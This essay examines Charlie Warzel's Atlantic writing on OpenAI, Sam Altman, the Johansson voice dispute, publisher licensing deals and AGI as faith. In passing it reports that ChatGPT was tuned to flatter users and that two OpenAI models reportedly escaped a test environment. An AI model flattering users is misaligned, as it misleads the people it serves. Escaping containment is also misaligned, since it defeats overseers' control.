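# Charlie Warzel's Atlantic commentary on OpenAI, Sam Altman and AI culture

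## Who is Charlie Warzel, and how did he come to write about AI?

Charlie Warzel is an American journalist who covers technology and the internet. He is a staff writer at The Atlantic, where he writes a newsletter and hosts a weekly podcast, both called *Galaxy Brain*. For most of his career he wrote mainly about social media, privacy and misinformation. Since 2022 he has also written about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of human work. Much of that writing is about OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

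In 2022 and early 2023, Warzel was mostly a curious user of the new AI tools, and he publicly criticized himself for using one carelessly before he criticized anyone else for it. His later columns on OpenAI are hostile. In May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected to a ChatGPT voice that she said resembled hers, he argued that OpenAI treats consent as an obstacle. In other essays, he has described belief in the company's ultimate goal as a kind of faith.

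### OpenAI, ChatGPT and Sam Altman

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The definition is loose, so two people who say AGI is close may mean different things. In 2019 the laboratory added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, because training large models costs more than donors were likely to give. Microsoft began investing that year. Altman, who had been running the start-up investor Y Combinator, became chief executive.

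OpenAI became famous for ChatGPT, a chatbot it released on 30 November 2022. A user types a request, called a prompt, and a language model writes the reply. The model is a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. *Adapting to AI 101* (Cohen, 2023) describes a "scramble" to develop and adopt such software after the release, soon followed by lawsuits, strikes and government inquiries. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

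On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave the public almost no detail about its reasons. Nearly all of the company's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted him out had left the board.

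### From privacy reporting to a newsletter

Warzel was a producer at NBC News, a technology writer at Adweek and a senior technology writer at BuzzFeed News before he joined the opinion section of The New York Times in 2019, according to Better Reading's *Charlie Warzel*. At the Times he was lead writer of the Privacy Project. He also co-wrote "One Nation Tracked", a seven-part investigation of smartphone location tracking that made him a finalist for the 2020 Livingston Award, according to his publisher's author page, Penguin Random House's *Charlie Warzel*. The series clearly resembles his later complaints about AI companies, because both concern companies that build a business on something they collect from people who may not know about it.

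His other long-running subject was attention. In an interview with Nieman Reports while he was still at the Times, he called it a "skeleton key" for understanding the things he covered, which then included the QAnon conspiracy movement. He tends to write about the people who live with a technology and the incentives of the people who sell it, and he explains little about how language models work.

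Warzel left the Times in the spring of 2021 to publish *Galaxy Brain* on Substack, a platform that lets writers sell newsletters directly to readers. After seven months he had more than 16,000 subscribers, of whom a little over 1,400 paid, according to a farewell post quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Atlantic jumps on the paid newsletter bandwagon with nine new emails* (2021). He earned considerably less than he had at the Times. He thought his beat was too broad to sell, because the profitable newsletters served a niche and their subscribers could often charge them to an employer. He also depended on Twitter for new readers and believed he had reached the limit of how many it could bring him.

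On 2 November 2021 The Atlantic announced nine newsletters for its subscribers, including Warzel's *Galaxy Brain*. He told his readers that he was joining as a contributing writer and would also produce web pieces and features, in an announcement quoted in Birchtree's *Galaxy Brain is Moving to The Atlantic*. The magazine had made him a staff writer by 21 March 2023, when a podcast introduced him by that title. In its note on the appointment, which appears in Editor & Publisher's *The Atlantic announces hire of Charlie Warzel as staff writer*, the magazine described his beat as technology, with a broad interest in online extremism and the most powerful platforms, and did not mention AI.

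### The Midjourney picture

AI first entered Warzel's work through an illustration. In August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT was released, he published a newsletter about Alex Jones, the American radio host and conspiracy theorist. News outlets kept using the same few stock photographs for their Jones stories, and Warzel wanted something different. He typed a description into Midjourney, a program that turns written prompts into images, and ran the resulting cartoon of Jones at the top of the newsletter, with a caption crediting the program.

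As The Decoder recounts in *Artists and designers protest against AI-generated graphics*, artists saw a well-known magazine using an AI-generated image where it might have paid an illustrator, and feared that other publications would do the same to save money. Their posts drew tens of thousands of likes. Warzel answered that the choice had been his alone and that he would otherwise have used a stock photo, so no illustrator had lost a commission. His explanation did not calm the critics. Strangers sent him abuse, and others wrote to ask why he was receiving it.

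He then wrote about the affair in "I Went Viral in the Bad Way", for which he interviewed the artist and editor Matt Bors, one of the people with most reason to be angry. Bors was alarmed mainly by how fast the images were improving. In a passage that Six Colors reproduced in *AI art and the fate of the artist* (2022), he also said that online illustration was already in a poor state, because websites filled their pages with stock photography and embedded social media posts. He thought AI would "devalue art in the long run".

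Warzel apologized and admitted that he had not thought about the ethics and had only wanted his newsletter to stand out. He decided to stop using Midjourney and similar tools for illustration, except to show examples when writing about the technology. In the passage that Willison (2022) preserved, he explained that "the optics are shitty" and that he did not want to help set a precedent. His concern about training data matters more for his later work. Midjourney had learned from images on the internet, most of them by human artists, and he said it might be drawing on their work "without any compensation or disclosure".

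That question was about consent, and he asked it cautiously, nearly two years before the Johansson column. He did not claim to know what Midjourney's training set contained, or say that using it broke the law. The law was unsettled. In a single paragraph, Six Colors, a site about Apple and technology, suggested that training on copyrighted art might infringe the artists' rights, and that blending all the art on the internet into something new might be as clear a case of fair use as one could find.

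His defense about the stock photo is weaker than it looks. In *AI, artists, Twitter, oh my* (pelvicsorcery, 2022), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, one commenter objected that photographers are artists too, and that a picture agency that loses customers has less reason to pay them. Other commenters thought the outrage absurd, and pelvicsorcery found Warzel far harder on himself than he needed to be. Both reactions seem fair. Nobody lost their livelihood over one cartoon, but the protesters were worried about what would happen if such cartoons became common, and Warzel ended up agreeing with them on that point.

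### Talking to machines

Warzel stayed interested in the technology despite the backlash. In February 2023, the day after Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that ran on ChatGPT's technology, The Atlantic published his column *The Most Important Job Skill of This Century*. The column argued, more cautiously than its headline, that writing prompts could become a vital skill if enthusiasts were right about generative AI.

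He explained the idea with a school assignment. A simple request to ChatGPT for a five-paragraph report on *Animal Farm* produces something forgettable and perhaps wrong, but the result is much better if the prompt specifies the level, the style, the literary tradition and an essay by Orwell to draw on. He was not good at writing prompts himself. He and his eight-year-old nephew had tried to make Midjourney draw a flea surfing a tsunami and fighting a giant wasp. The first flea was not cartoonish enough, and after he adjusted the prompt, the picture was so realistic that it scared the boy.

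Most of the column consists of conversations with people who were better at prompting AI than Warzel. A Spanish seller on PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, had become its sixth most popular vendor and earned just over 800 euros since September. Meg Conley, a writer who has trouble forming mental images, stayed up late describing scenes to Midjourney until the picture on the screen felt right. Dan Shipper, an entrepreneur, used ChatGPT to summarize concepts and turn his notes into outlines for blog posts. He compared it to a bright junior employee who makes subtle mistakes and bluffs when he has no answer. Such bluffs are usually called hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. To guard against them, Shipper used the tool only on subjects he knew well enough to check.

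At this point, Warzel thought the tools could produce useful drafts and striking pictures when used by someone with taste and subject knowledge, but were unreliable otherwise. He was mostly troubled by how hard it was to tell hype from real enthusiasm while companies were investing billions of dollars in the field. The prompts charmed him, and he found them more interesting than the output. He ended by calling prompt writing the one part of an uncertain future that felt "distinctly human".

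The column has two weaknesses. Everyone Warzel interviewed liked the tools, and he doesn't discuss whose art Midjourney was trained on, the issue that had embarrassed him six months earlier. To his credit, he included a rebuttal to his own prediction. Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to him that prompt writing might be a placeholder. Early search engines had rewarded experts who knew the right operators, but then Google got better at handling clumsy queries, and language models might do the same. "He could be right," Warzel wrote. Three years later, his own podcast was discussing AI agents that work in the background like personal assistants, which is much closer to Mollick's guess than to the column's headline.

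GPT-4 arrived five weeks after the column. On 21 March 2023 Warzel was the guest on a podcast by his Atlantic colleague Derek Thompson. Thompson (2023) billed the episode, *The AI Revolution Could Be Bigger and Weirder Than We Can Imagine*, as a conversation about what the model could do, the most interesting uses people had found, its effect on work, and why some people expected it to bring about the apocalypse. The same week the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology wrote in The New York Times that the race to dominate the market "should not set the speed" at which companies deploy AI, and warned of a threat to the foundations of society. Warzel's February column has none of that urgency. He was then asking what the tools were like to use, and was not yet much interested in the conduct of the companies that made them.

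### Articles, columns and conversations

Warzel works in several forms, some stronger as evidence than others. For his reported articles, he gathers documents, data or testimony that can establish that something happened. These articles include "One Nation Tracked" and "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI". He and the reporter Karen Hao published the latter in The Atlantic two days after Altman's dismissal, drawing on conversations with ten current and former employees.

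Most of his writing on AI interprets facts reported largely by other people. When he moved to The Atlantic, he told his readers, in a passage that Poynter quoted, "I don't break tons of news these days", and described his recent work as explanatory or analytical. Such a column can be persuasive, and a columnist can notice a pattern that the reporters missed, but if the underlying report was wrong or incomplete, the column will have the same fault. When Warzel writes that OpenAI has a certain attitude to consent, he is drawing an inference from events, and a reader can agree that all the events happened without accepting the inference.

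An interview can show what a person said, and sometimes what that person saw. Bors knew the illustration market firsthand, so his description of it deserves some trust, but an interview can't establish his forecast that AI would devalue art.

Warzel's podcast, *Galaxy Brain*, released a trailer on 4 November 2025 and its first episode, with the YouTuber Hank Green as guest, on 14 November, according to the feed of The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain* (2025). Warzel wanted the show to be a "grounding force" for people lost in the flood of online information, and promised "No slop, bots, or spam", as MediaPost reported in *'The Atlantic' Starts Podcast To Make Sense Of The 'Online Firehose'*. Of the 32 episodes up to 12 June 2026 listed on Play Podcasts' *Galaxy Brain* page, about a third deal mainly with AI, including episodes on autonomous weapons, data centers and the sexualized images that users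 made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The show also covers weather apps, Netflix and robot umpires.

Opinions and reporting from guests on Warzel's show belong to the guests, not to him. In December 2025, for example, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times told him how OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to be more engaging and more flattering while the company competed for daily users. That finding rests on her work at the Times. Attribution is harder when host and guest develop ideas together. The summary of a February 2026 episode with Jasmine Sun, a writer who chronicles the AI scene in San Francisco, describes the boom as part gold rush and part "quasi-religious devotion" to building an alien intelligence. The phrase sounds like Warzel, but the summary is unsigned and describes a conversation between two people, so his essays are better evidence of his own views.

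## What did he conclude from the Scarlett Johansson voice dispute, and was he right?

Scarlett Johansson refused to voice ChatGPT, then complained that one of its voices sounded like hers. Warzel concluded that OpenAI disregarded consent because it believed its goal mattered more than ordinary rules. He had good grounds for saying that AI companies train on work they never asked to use, and that Altman behaved badly towards Johansson. But the voice belonged to another actress, whom OpenAI had hired before it approached Johansson, so the dispute is a poor example of the wider problem.

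### From the casting call to the withdrawal of Sky

OpenAI recorded the voice called Sky before Altman approached Johansson, according to the timeline in the company's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). Its casting directors issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The company chose five voices and recorded the actors in San Francisco in June and July. On 11 September Altman spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declined through her agent a week later, and on 25 September OpenAI released the five voices, including Sky.

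Johansson was an obvious person to ask because she plays an AI assistant with whom a lonely man falls in love in Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*, which Altman has called his favorite movie. She recalled in a statement that he told her her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy about AI, as quoted in NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024).

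On 13 May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold more natural spoken conversations. In the live demonstration Sky bantered and flirted with employees, and many viewers immediately thought of Johansson. Altman posted the single word "her" on X. Shortly before the event he had asked Johansson's team whether she would reconsider. Johansson says this was two days before the demonstration. OpenAI says it was on 10 May, three days before, and that Altman was asking about a future additional voice. The event took place before the two could speak.

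Johansson's lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking exactly how it had made Sky. The company withdrew the voice on 19 May, and Johansson said it had "reluctantly agreed" to do so (Gerut, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*). On 20 May she said publicly that she was shocked and angry, and that her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from hers. Altman replied that the voice "was never intended to resemble hers", that OpenAI had cast Sky's voice actress before contacting Johansson, and that it had paused Sky out of respect for Johansson.

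### The argument of the column

Warzel's *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* (2024), published in The Atlantic on 21 May, begins with the voice dispute and treats it fairly carefully. Warzel attributed most of the story to Johansson, often used "allegedly", and invited readers to listen for themselves. He did not say that OpenAI had cloned her voice, but he called Altman's post "reasonably damning" because it implied that Altman knew about the likeness and was even proud of it.

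Warzel then turned to training data. He wrote that generative AI depends on material that companies scrape from the internet, generally without the consent of the people who made or own it, and that the companies give evasive answers when asked where their data came from. He saw Johansson's experience as a small version of the same "raw deal". He had worried about this in 2022 over his own Midjourney picture, but now he was accusing the companies.

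Warzel then read the companies' evasions as a sign that they consider a future superintelligence too important to be held back by concerns such as copyright. He drew on a profile of Altman by his Atlantic colleague Ross Andersen, who had written that voters had a say in the Apollo missions, but that Altman was going "full throttle" without waiting for them to have a similar say in AI. Altman had told Andersen that people in liberal democracies should want OpenAI, rather than authoritarian governments, to succeed.

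The last step was the message that nobody can stop any of this. Warzel took it from a video that a group of effective altruists in the Netherlands had posted on YouTube the previous autumn. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about advanced AI.) In the video, OpenAI engineer Jeff Wu said it was "kind of deeply unfair" that a group of people could build AI and take everyone's jobs, and that "there's nothing you can do to stop them right now". He suggested raising awareness, getting governments to care, or joining the company for one of the few remaining jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked there, added that AGI would create tremendous wealth, and that the more fairly it was shared, the more certain it was that everyone would be rich. Warzel pointed out that there was no evidence it would be shared evenly. He called the exchange "the unvarnished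 logic of OpenAI" and described that logic as cold and paternalistic.

He made the case again that week in a radio interview, NPR's *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy*. He thought the story had stuck because Johansson was famous and powerful, and people wondered what a company that would do this to her might do to "little old me". When the host asked whether China would build AGI if American companies did not, Warzel said the argument was very convenient for those companies, and that accepting it meant taking their word that AGI was close, or even possible. He was slightly less fatalistic than in the column, saying that successful lawsuits over likeness or copyright might slow the industry a little, though he thought only a slowdown in the technology itself could slow it much.

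### Did OpenAI copy Johansson?

Critics accused OpenAI of three different things that week: cloning Johansson's voice, seeking out a voice that resembled hers, and disregarding her refusal.

The popular charge that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice is almost certainly false. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* called the demonstration one of "a Johansson voice clone", and Gerut wrote in Fortune that Sky was "essentially her vocal clone". But on 22 May, the day after Warzel's column, The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* reported that OpenAI had hired the Sky actress months before Altman contacted Johansson. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging and charismatic voices. The actress's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. The Post also heard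 short recordings of the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. OpenAI supplied the documents and the agent had a client to protect, so neither is a neutral source, but the recordings are much harder to dismiss.

A speech laboratory at Arizona State University then compared the voices at NPR's request. The researchers used several AI models that rate how alike two voices are to compare Sky, as heard in the demonstration, with Johansson and about 600 other professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported that Johansson was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were. About a dozen actresses may therefore have been closer, and the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above Johansson. The laboratory also estimated the length of the throat, mouth and nasal passages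 that would produce each voice, and got the same result for both. Sky was slightly higher-pitched, less breathy and more expressive. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, judged the voices "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew (2024) reported that a synthetic media expert had found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice.

So the likeness listeners heard was real, but it is harder to settle whether OpenAI wanted one. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on how its models behave, told The Washington Post that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, made the casting decisions alone, and that Altman was on a world tour for much of the process. Murati told NPR that she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice. Altman's fondness for the film, his two requests to Johansson and his post are evidence that OpenAI did want a likeness. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer,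 told the Post that if nobody intended a resemblance, OpenAI would have to explain why Altman contacted Johansson just before the launch. Alexis Conneau, an audio researcher at OpenAI, also encouraged the comparison when he left to found a start-up, writing that he had been at OpenAI "building #Her". He nevertheless told Fortune (2024) that nobody had meant the voice to mimic Johansson.

The evidence in OpenAI's favor is also incomplete, because the Post's findings mostly concern casting in 2023, while Johansson was reacting to how Sky sounded in May 2024 on a new, more expressive model. OpenAI could have brought the delivery closer to the film without changing the actress. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and NPR could not establish whether Altman ever privately told the casting team to use Johansson as inspiration. The most likely account is that OpenAI did not go looking for a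 Johansson soundalike, and that Altman enjoyed the resemblance once other people noticed it.

The charge that OpenAI disregarded a refusal matters most to Warzel's argument, but he got the timing wrong. He wrote that after Altman's second approach the company "debuted Sky two days later", when Sky had already been available in ChatGPT for more than seven months. The mistake makes the affair look like a 1980s case that Mitch Glazier, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, brought up in the Post. Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in its advertisements and hired an impersonator after she declined. Midler won on appeal. OpenAI, by contrast, hired and recorded its actress before approaching Johansson, and released the voices it already had after Johansson said no.

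OpenAI respected Johansson's refusal in the narrow sense that it did not use her voice for ChatGPT. But Altman had also wanted the reassurance that audiences would get from hearing someone they knew. He took some of that reassurance anyway with a one-word post on X, days after asking her a second time and before they had spoken. The evidence supports that complaint, though it is less serious than the charge that OpenAI would "plow ahead, consent be damned".

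The Johansson dispute is also a strange case to pair with training data, because voice actors were among the few people OpenAI did ask. The Sky actress auditioned for the job and said she knew what she was agreeing to. Jang said she had played the actors a sample of their AI voices and given them a chance to back out. OpenAI says it pays its voice actors above top-of-market rates for as long as it uses their voices, so the actress may have lost income as well as the part when it withdrew Sky. She said the backlash felt personal, since "it's just my natural voice". Artists and writers whose work went into training sets were generally neither paid nor given a chance to decline. Warzel's complaint on their behalf does not depend on the Johansson dispute and would have been stronger without it.

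The affair also doesn't fit his claim that people cannot stop OpenAI. Johansson stopped it from using the Sky voice within a week of the demonstration. His remark on the radio was closer to the truth: a film star with lawyers can get a voice withdrawn, but an illustrator who finds her drawings in a training set probably can't get them removed.

### Did OpenAI have one logic?

Warzel gives less evidence for OpenAI's motives than for its behavior. He quotes nobody at the company who says that AGI excuses it from copyright law. He infers that belief from the way technology companies dodge questions about their data, but there are more ordinary explanations. Publishers were already suing them, which gave them good reason to say little. A company may also scrape the internet simply because licenses cost money.

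The video is weaker support than it first appears. Wu sounded unhappy about the situation he described, and his suggestions included raising awareness and getting governments to care. Warzel quotes those words, but a few lines later he paraphrases them as merely advice to "get on board".

Warzel's use of Kokotajlo is a bigger problem. Kokotajlo is one of the two people Warzel chose to illustrate OpenAI's logic, but he had resigned in April 2024, before the column appeared, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Warzel introduces him only as Wu's colleague.

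Jan Leike, who led a team that worked on controlling advanced AI, resigned four days before the column and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to remove Altman the previous November, announced his departure the same week. Platformer, which reported both exits, also described a Vox investigation which found that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees for life from criticizing the company. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity. Altman apologized and said OpenAI would remove the equity provision.

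These departures make it hard to argue that OpenAI had one logic in 2024. Its staff disagreed sharply about how to pursue AGI, and the exit agreements probably hid some of the disagreement from outsiders. But a narrower version of Warzel's claim is easier to defend, because several of the people who most wanted the company to slow down had lost the argument and left, while Altman, whose attitude the column mainly describes, was still in charge.

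### The hostage comparison and The Atlantic's own agreement

Warzel saw the same pressure in content-licensing agreements, under which publishers let AI companies use their articles, usually for payment. OpenAI had signed them with Reddit, Axel Springer and Dotdash Meredith, among others. An unnamed technology executive compared the agreements to a hostage situation. If AI companies are going to scrape a publisher's website anyway, the executive argued, the publisher may as well take a "paltry fee" while it can.

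Eight days later, on 29 May, Warzel's employer announced a deal with OpenAI. The agreement runs for several years and lets OpenAI train its models on The Atlantic's archive, which goes back to 1857, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI may also use current articles to answer questions in ChatGPT, with a citation and a link. The magazine's product team gets access to OpenAI's technology for an experimental site called Atlantic Labs and gives feedback in return. In its announcement, *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), OpenAI promised the magazine a say in how its products present news.

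Neither side disclosed the fee, so outsiders can't judge whether it was paltry. OpenAI was reportedly offering news organizations $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), although News Corp reportedly got more than $250 million over five years.

"AI is coming. It is coming quickly," Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, said in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024), and he wanted the magazine to be part of the transition. That is close to the attitude Warzel had criticized, though Thompson was describing an opportunity. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, Thompson answered the charge that publishers were giving in by arguing that each deal helps to establish a market, makes it easier for other publishers to get paid, and even makes The New York Times more likely to win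 its copyright suit against OpenAI. The last point is plausible because American courts deciding whether copying is fair use consider the harm to the market for the original, and signed licenses are evidence that such a market exists.

The staff were much less pleased. In NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI*, the unionized employees said they were "deeply troubled" and had learned of the agreement largely from outside sources. Harrison Dupré's *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI* reported that journalists later wrote to Thompson and the editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Goldberg. They complained that ChatGPT was inventing links to the magazine's articles and sending readers to other sites' summaries of its reporting, and that OpenAI had demanded reporters' notes in its litigation with the Times. They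 wanted management to bring a proposal on AI to the bargaining table.

Warzel's column complained that companies took work without the consent of "creators or copyright owners", as if the two would usually agree. At The Atlantic, the owner consented but many of the creators objected. A licensing agreement can therefore resolve the publisher's complaint without resolving the writers'.

On 7 June, after talking to several executives who had negotiated with OpenAI, Warzel reported in The Atlantic that the company seemed "far more interested in real-time access to news sites" for its coming search tools than in training data (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2024). This complicates the hostage comparison. A company that has already scraped an archive has little reason to pay for it, but it also needs new articles, which a publisher can try to withhold or go to court over. In February 2025, The Atlantic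 joined other publishers in suing the AI company Cohere, which they accuse of copying articles even from behind paywalls and from sites that had blocked its software. If the accusation is true, the unnamed executive was right about the scraping but too pessimistic about what publishers could do in response.

The Atlantic also told readers about its own interest. In its article on the agreement, *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, Thompson said the deal would change nothing editorially, and a note in parentheses explained that the editorial team does not report to him. Press Gazette still included the agreement in its list of signed deals in June 2026, and neither company has announced its end. In September 2026, Thompson discussed what it "has and hasn't delivered" on Kafka's podcast, in the episode *The Atlantic's CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*.

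By then Thompson had his own AI podcast, on which he interviewed Altman. In *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, Tani (2026) reported for Semafor that some of the newsroom complained he was undercutting its efforts to book the same guests. Owens (2026) quoted the report at length in *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*, but thought the arrangement harmless because Thompson has no power over what the magazine publishes. Warzel's work gives no reason to doubt that, since he was hostile to OpenAI both before and after his employer took its money.

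## Why does he describe belief in AGI as a faith?

Warzel calls AI a technology of faith because the people selling it want the public to judge it by what it may become rather than what it does now. He mostly objects that no present evidence can count against a company that treats every fault as temporary and every benefit as imminent. But before making that argument, he had reported on people at OpenAI whose belief in AGI looked more literally religious.

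### Belief and money at OpenAI

In "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", Warzel and Karen Hao described Altman's November 2023 dismissal as "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", a passage that appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps*. One group wanted to turn the technology into products quickly, while the other feared AI could threaten human survival and wanted to control it with extreme caution.

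In *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hao explained to Hendrix (2023) how the split developed. Some people joined because they were excited about the products, and others because they trusted the nonprofit in charge to stop development if necessary. ChatGPT made both groups more certain. The first saw its 100 million users as proof of commercial potential, while the second saw some of those users abusing the tool and concluded that they had been right to worry.

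Sutskever, the chief scientist, was the most striking believer. He led employees in a chant of "feel the AGI" at the company's 2022 holiday party, and according to Hao he used to remind colleagues they were building a superintelligence that would love humanity. She told Hendrix that he had believed things "with a religious fervor" since he was a doctoral student. He also co-wrote a paper as a student that helped start the modern AI boom, so his fervor doesn't show that he was wrong.

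Three days after the article appeared, Hao said she had "absolutely no idea" why the board had acted, so the power struggle was an interpretation, though a well-informed one. An extract from her later book, for which she interviewed more than 90 current and former employees, supports part of it. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever told three board members that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI". The board had also found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's safety procedures, and any board might dismiss a chief executive for that, regardless of its views on AGI.

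The day after Altman's dismissal, Warzel suggested on Threads that people "laser focused" on doom and on the abstract good of AGI might not have thought through the effect on a company that had invested $10 billion. fromjason.xyz's *My precious* (2023) preserves the post. When Altman returned, Warzel wrote an Atlantic column called "The Money Always Wins", which described the outcome as a dealmaker's triumph over OpenAI's charter, which ranks the good of humanity above profit. Microsoft had leverage because much of its investment reportedly consisted of computing power. It had also offered Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, their own research group, and it would have kept its access to OpenAI's technology whatever happened.

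Financial motives explain the end of the crisis much better than its beginning. A board that cared only about revenue would hardly have fired the head of the most sought-after start-up in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's commercial side kept growing after the crisis. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 the company had hired hundreds of people since ChatGPT's release, many of them from product, sales and marketing.

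Faith and commercial interest also reinforce each other. If AGI requires enormous amounts of computing, a sincere believer needs investors, and the promise of AGI attracts them. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, described AGI as a driver of investment and sales and as a tool for marketing and recruitment. Hao was harsher in her book, calling generative AI a "fantastical, all-purpose excuse" for OpenAI to seek wealth and power (quoted in Reformed Journal, 2026).

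Her description may fit some executives, but it doesn't fit employees whose beliefs work against their employers' interests. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The request came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment (Fortune, 2026). Signing a letter is easy, and a government-set pace would bind competitors too, but a group that used AGI only as a sales pitch would have no obvious reason to ask for ways to slow its development.

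### The health coach

Warzel's main example of faith is Thrive AI Health, which the OpenAI Startup Fund and Arianna Huffington's wellness company, Thrive Global, announced on 8 July 2024 (Thrive Global, 2024). The new company planned to build an "AI health coach" that would use scientific research and each user's medical data to suggest better habits. Its research partners included Stanford Medicine, and its backers did not disclose how much they were investing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI Startup Fund, Arianna Huffington back new AI health coach venture*. In a Time op-ed, Altman and Huffington compared the project to the New Deal and said the coach might encourage someone to replace a third afternoon soda with water and lemon.

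Warzel interviewed them for *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, which The Atlantic published that month. He wrote that he normally ignored vaporware (products that have been announced but do not exist), but he wanted to hear how two rich entrepreneurs would persuade ordinary people to hand over their health data for such a product.

Neither founder could tell him what the product would look like. Huffington said it would be "available through every possible mode", perhaps including workplace software such as Microsoft Teams or Slack. Warzel mocked them for not knowing whether it would be an app, which was slightly unfair because their op-ed had promised "a mobile app", as Sadowski (2024) noted in *Why an 'AI health coach' won't solve the world's chronic disease problems*. The bigger problems were that nobody could try the coach and the founders gave no launch date.

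Altman said more about why people might use it. He had heard from users who typed their symptoms into ChatGPT, got a suggestion, took a test and were treated for something they hadn't been able to identify. He was also surprised by how much people would tell a language model, including things they could not discuss with a friend. This worried Warzel because insurers and data brokers would want the records. Altman said the company would have to make clear what it stored and what it used for training, and that in his experience people understood this "pretty well".

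Warzel then asked what safeguards the company might apply if an employer collected the data and used it against staff. Altman replied that society might decide on "some version of AI privilege", similar to the protection for what people tell doctors and lawyers, but he didn't say what the company would do. The idea deserves serious attention, since people confide in chatbots about the same subjects. But legal privilege mainly limits what a court can force someone to disclose, and would do little to stop an employer who already had the data from using it.

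Their answer on hallucinations was better. They said a coach trained on a narrow body of research, and limited to habits rather than diagnoses, could make good recommendations. That is sensible, because bad advice about soda does less harm than a false diagnosis. However, Altman's stories about why people wanted such a tool had been about diagnosis.

At the end Warzel asked Huffington and Altman why people should trust them. Huffington said the coach would be personal enough to help people change their behavior, which the current health system does not do. Altman said people want technology to make them healthier, and that health was one of "only a handful of use cases" where AI could transform the world. Warzel thought both answers sounded earnest but required "certain beliefs".

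At least one reader complained, fairly, that these weren't answers and that Warzel should have followed up. Altman explained why people might want the product and Huffington why it might work, but neither gave a reason to trust the people who would hold the data. Warzel could have asked who would own the records if the company were sold, or whether it would publish the results of an independent trial. He was too lenient in judging whether they sounded sincere, since sincere people can also run an unsafe service.

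### What became of Thrive AI Health?

In November 2024 TechCrunch found a demonstration of the coach and called it "bare-bones" in a report included in Creative Collaboration's *Sam Altman and Arianna Huffington's Thrive AI Health assistant* (2024). The coach looked like a limited version of ChatGPT that could discuss fitness tracker data and design workouts, according to TechRadar's *The AI health coach from OpenAI and Arianna Huffington*. One of its suggested questions was "What were my heart rate over the last week?" The company's website offered little except a sign-up form for a test version. Since then, the company has apparently neither launched the coach publicly nor announced that the project is over.

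Thrive Global then turned to a more tangible product. In October 2026 it and the laboratory company Labcorp began selling a health test that covers blood pressure, body mass index and three blood markers, as reported by Pennic (2026) in *Labcorp Partners with Thrive Global to Launch Thrive 5 Health Test*. Customers also get small daily habits to adopt. A month earlier, in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026), Huffington had attacked AI leaders for promising to cure all disease. She argued that they ignored human nature, because most chronic disease comes from how people live. Her argument partly fits with the 2024 coach, which was also supposed to change people's habits, but she had made grand predictions herself when she compared the coach to the New Deal.

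Other companies built health assistants. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, at first to a small group from a waiting list, according to Fortune (2026). Google (2026) announced in May that its Health Coach was becoming available worldwide. Warzel was right to doubt this particular company, but its failure was not evidence against the whole idea.

### When does a promise become an excuse?

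In *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, Warzel wrote that AI companies had responded to criticism for two years by dismissing false statements, stilted prose and pictures of malformed hands as kinks that better models would remove. He summed up their attitude as "Judge us not by what you see, but by what we imagine." This attitude let the industry change the standard whenever someone tried to evaluate it. Warzel accepted faith as a source of motivation but objected to blind faith, because it gives power to those who profit from it and creates an opening for grifters.

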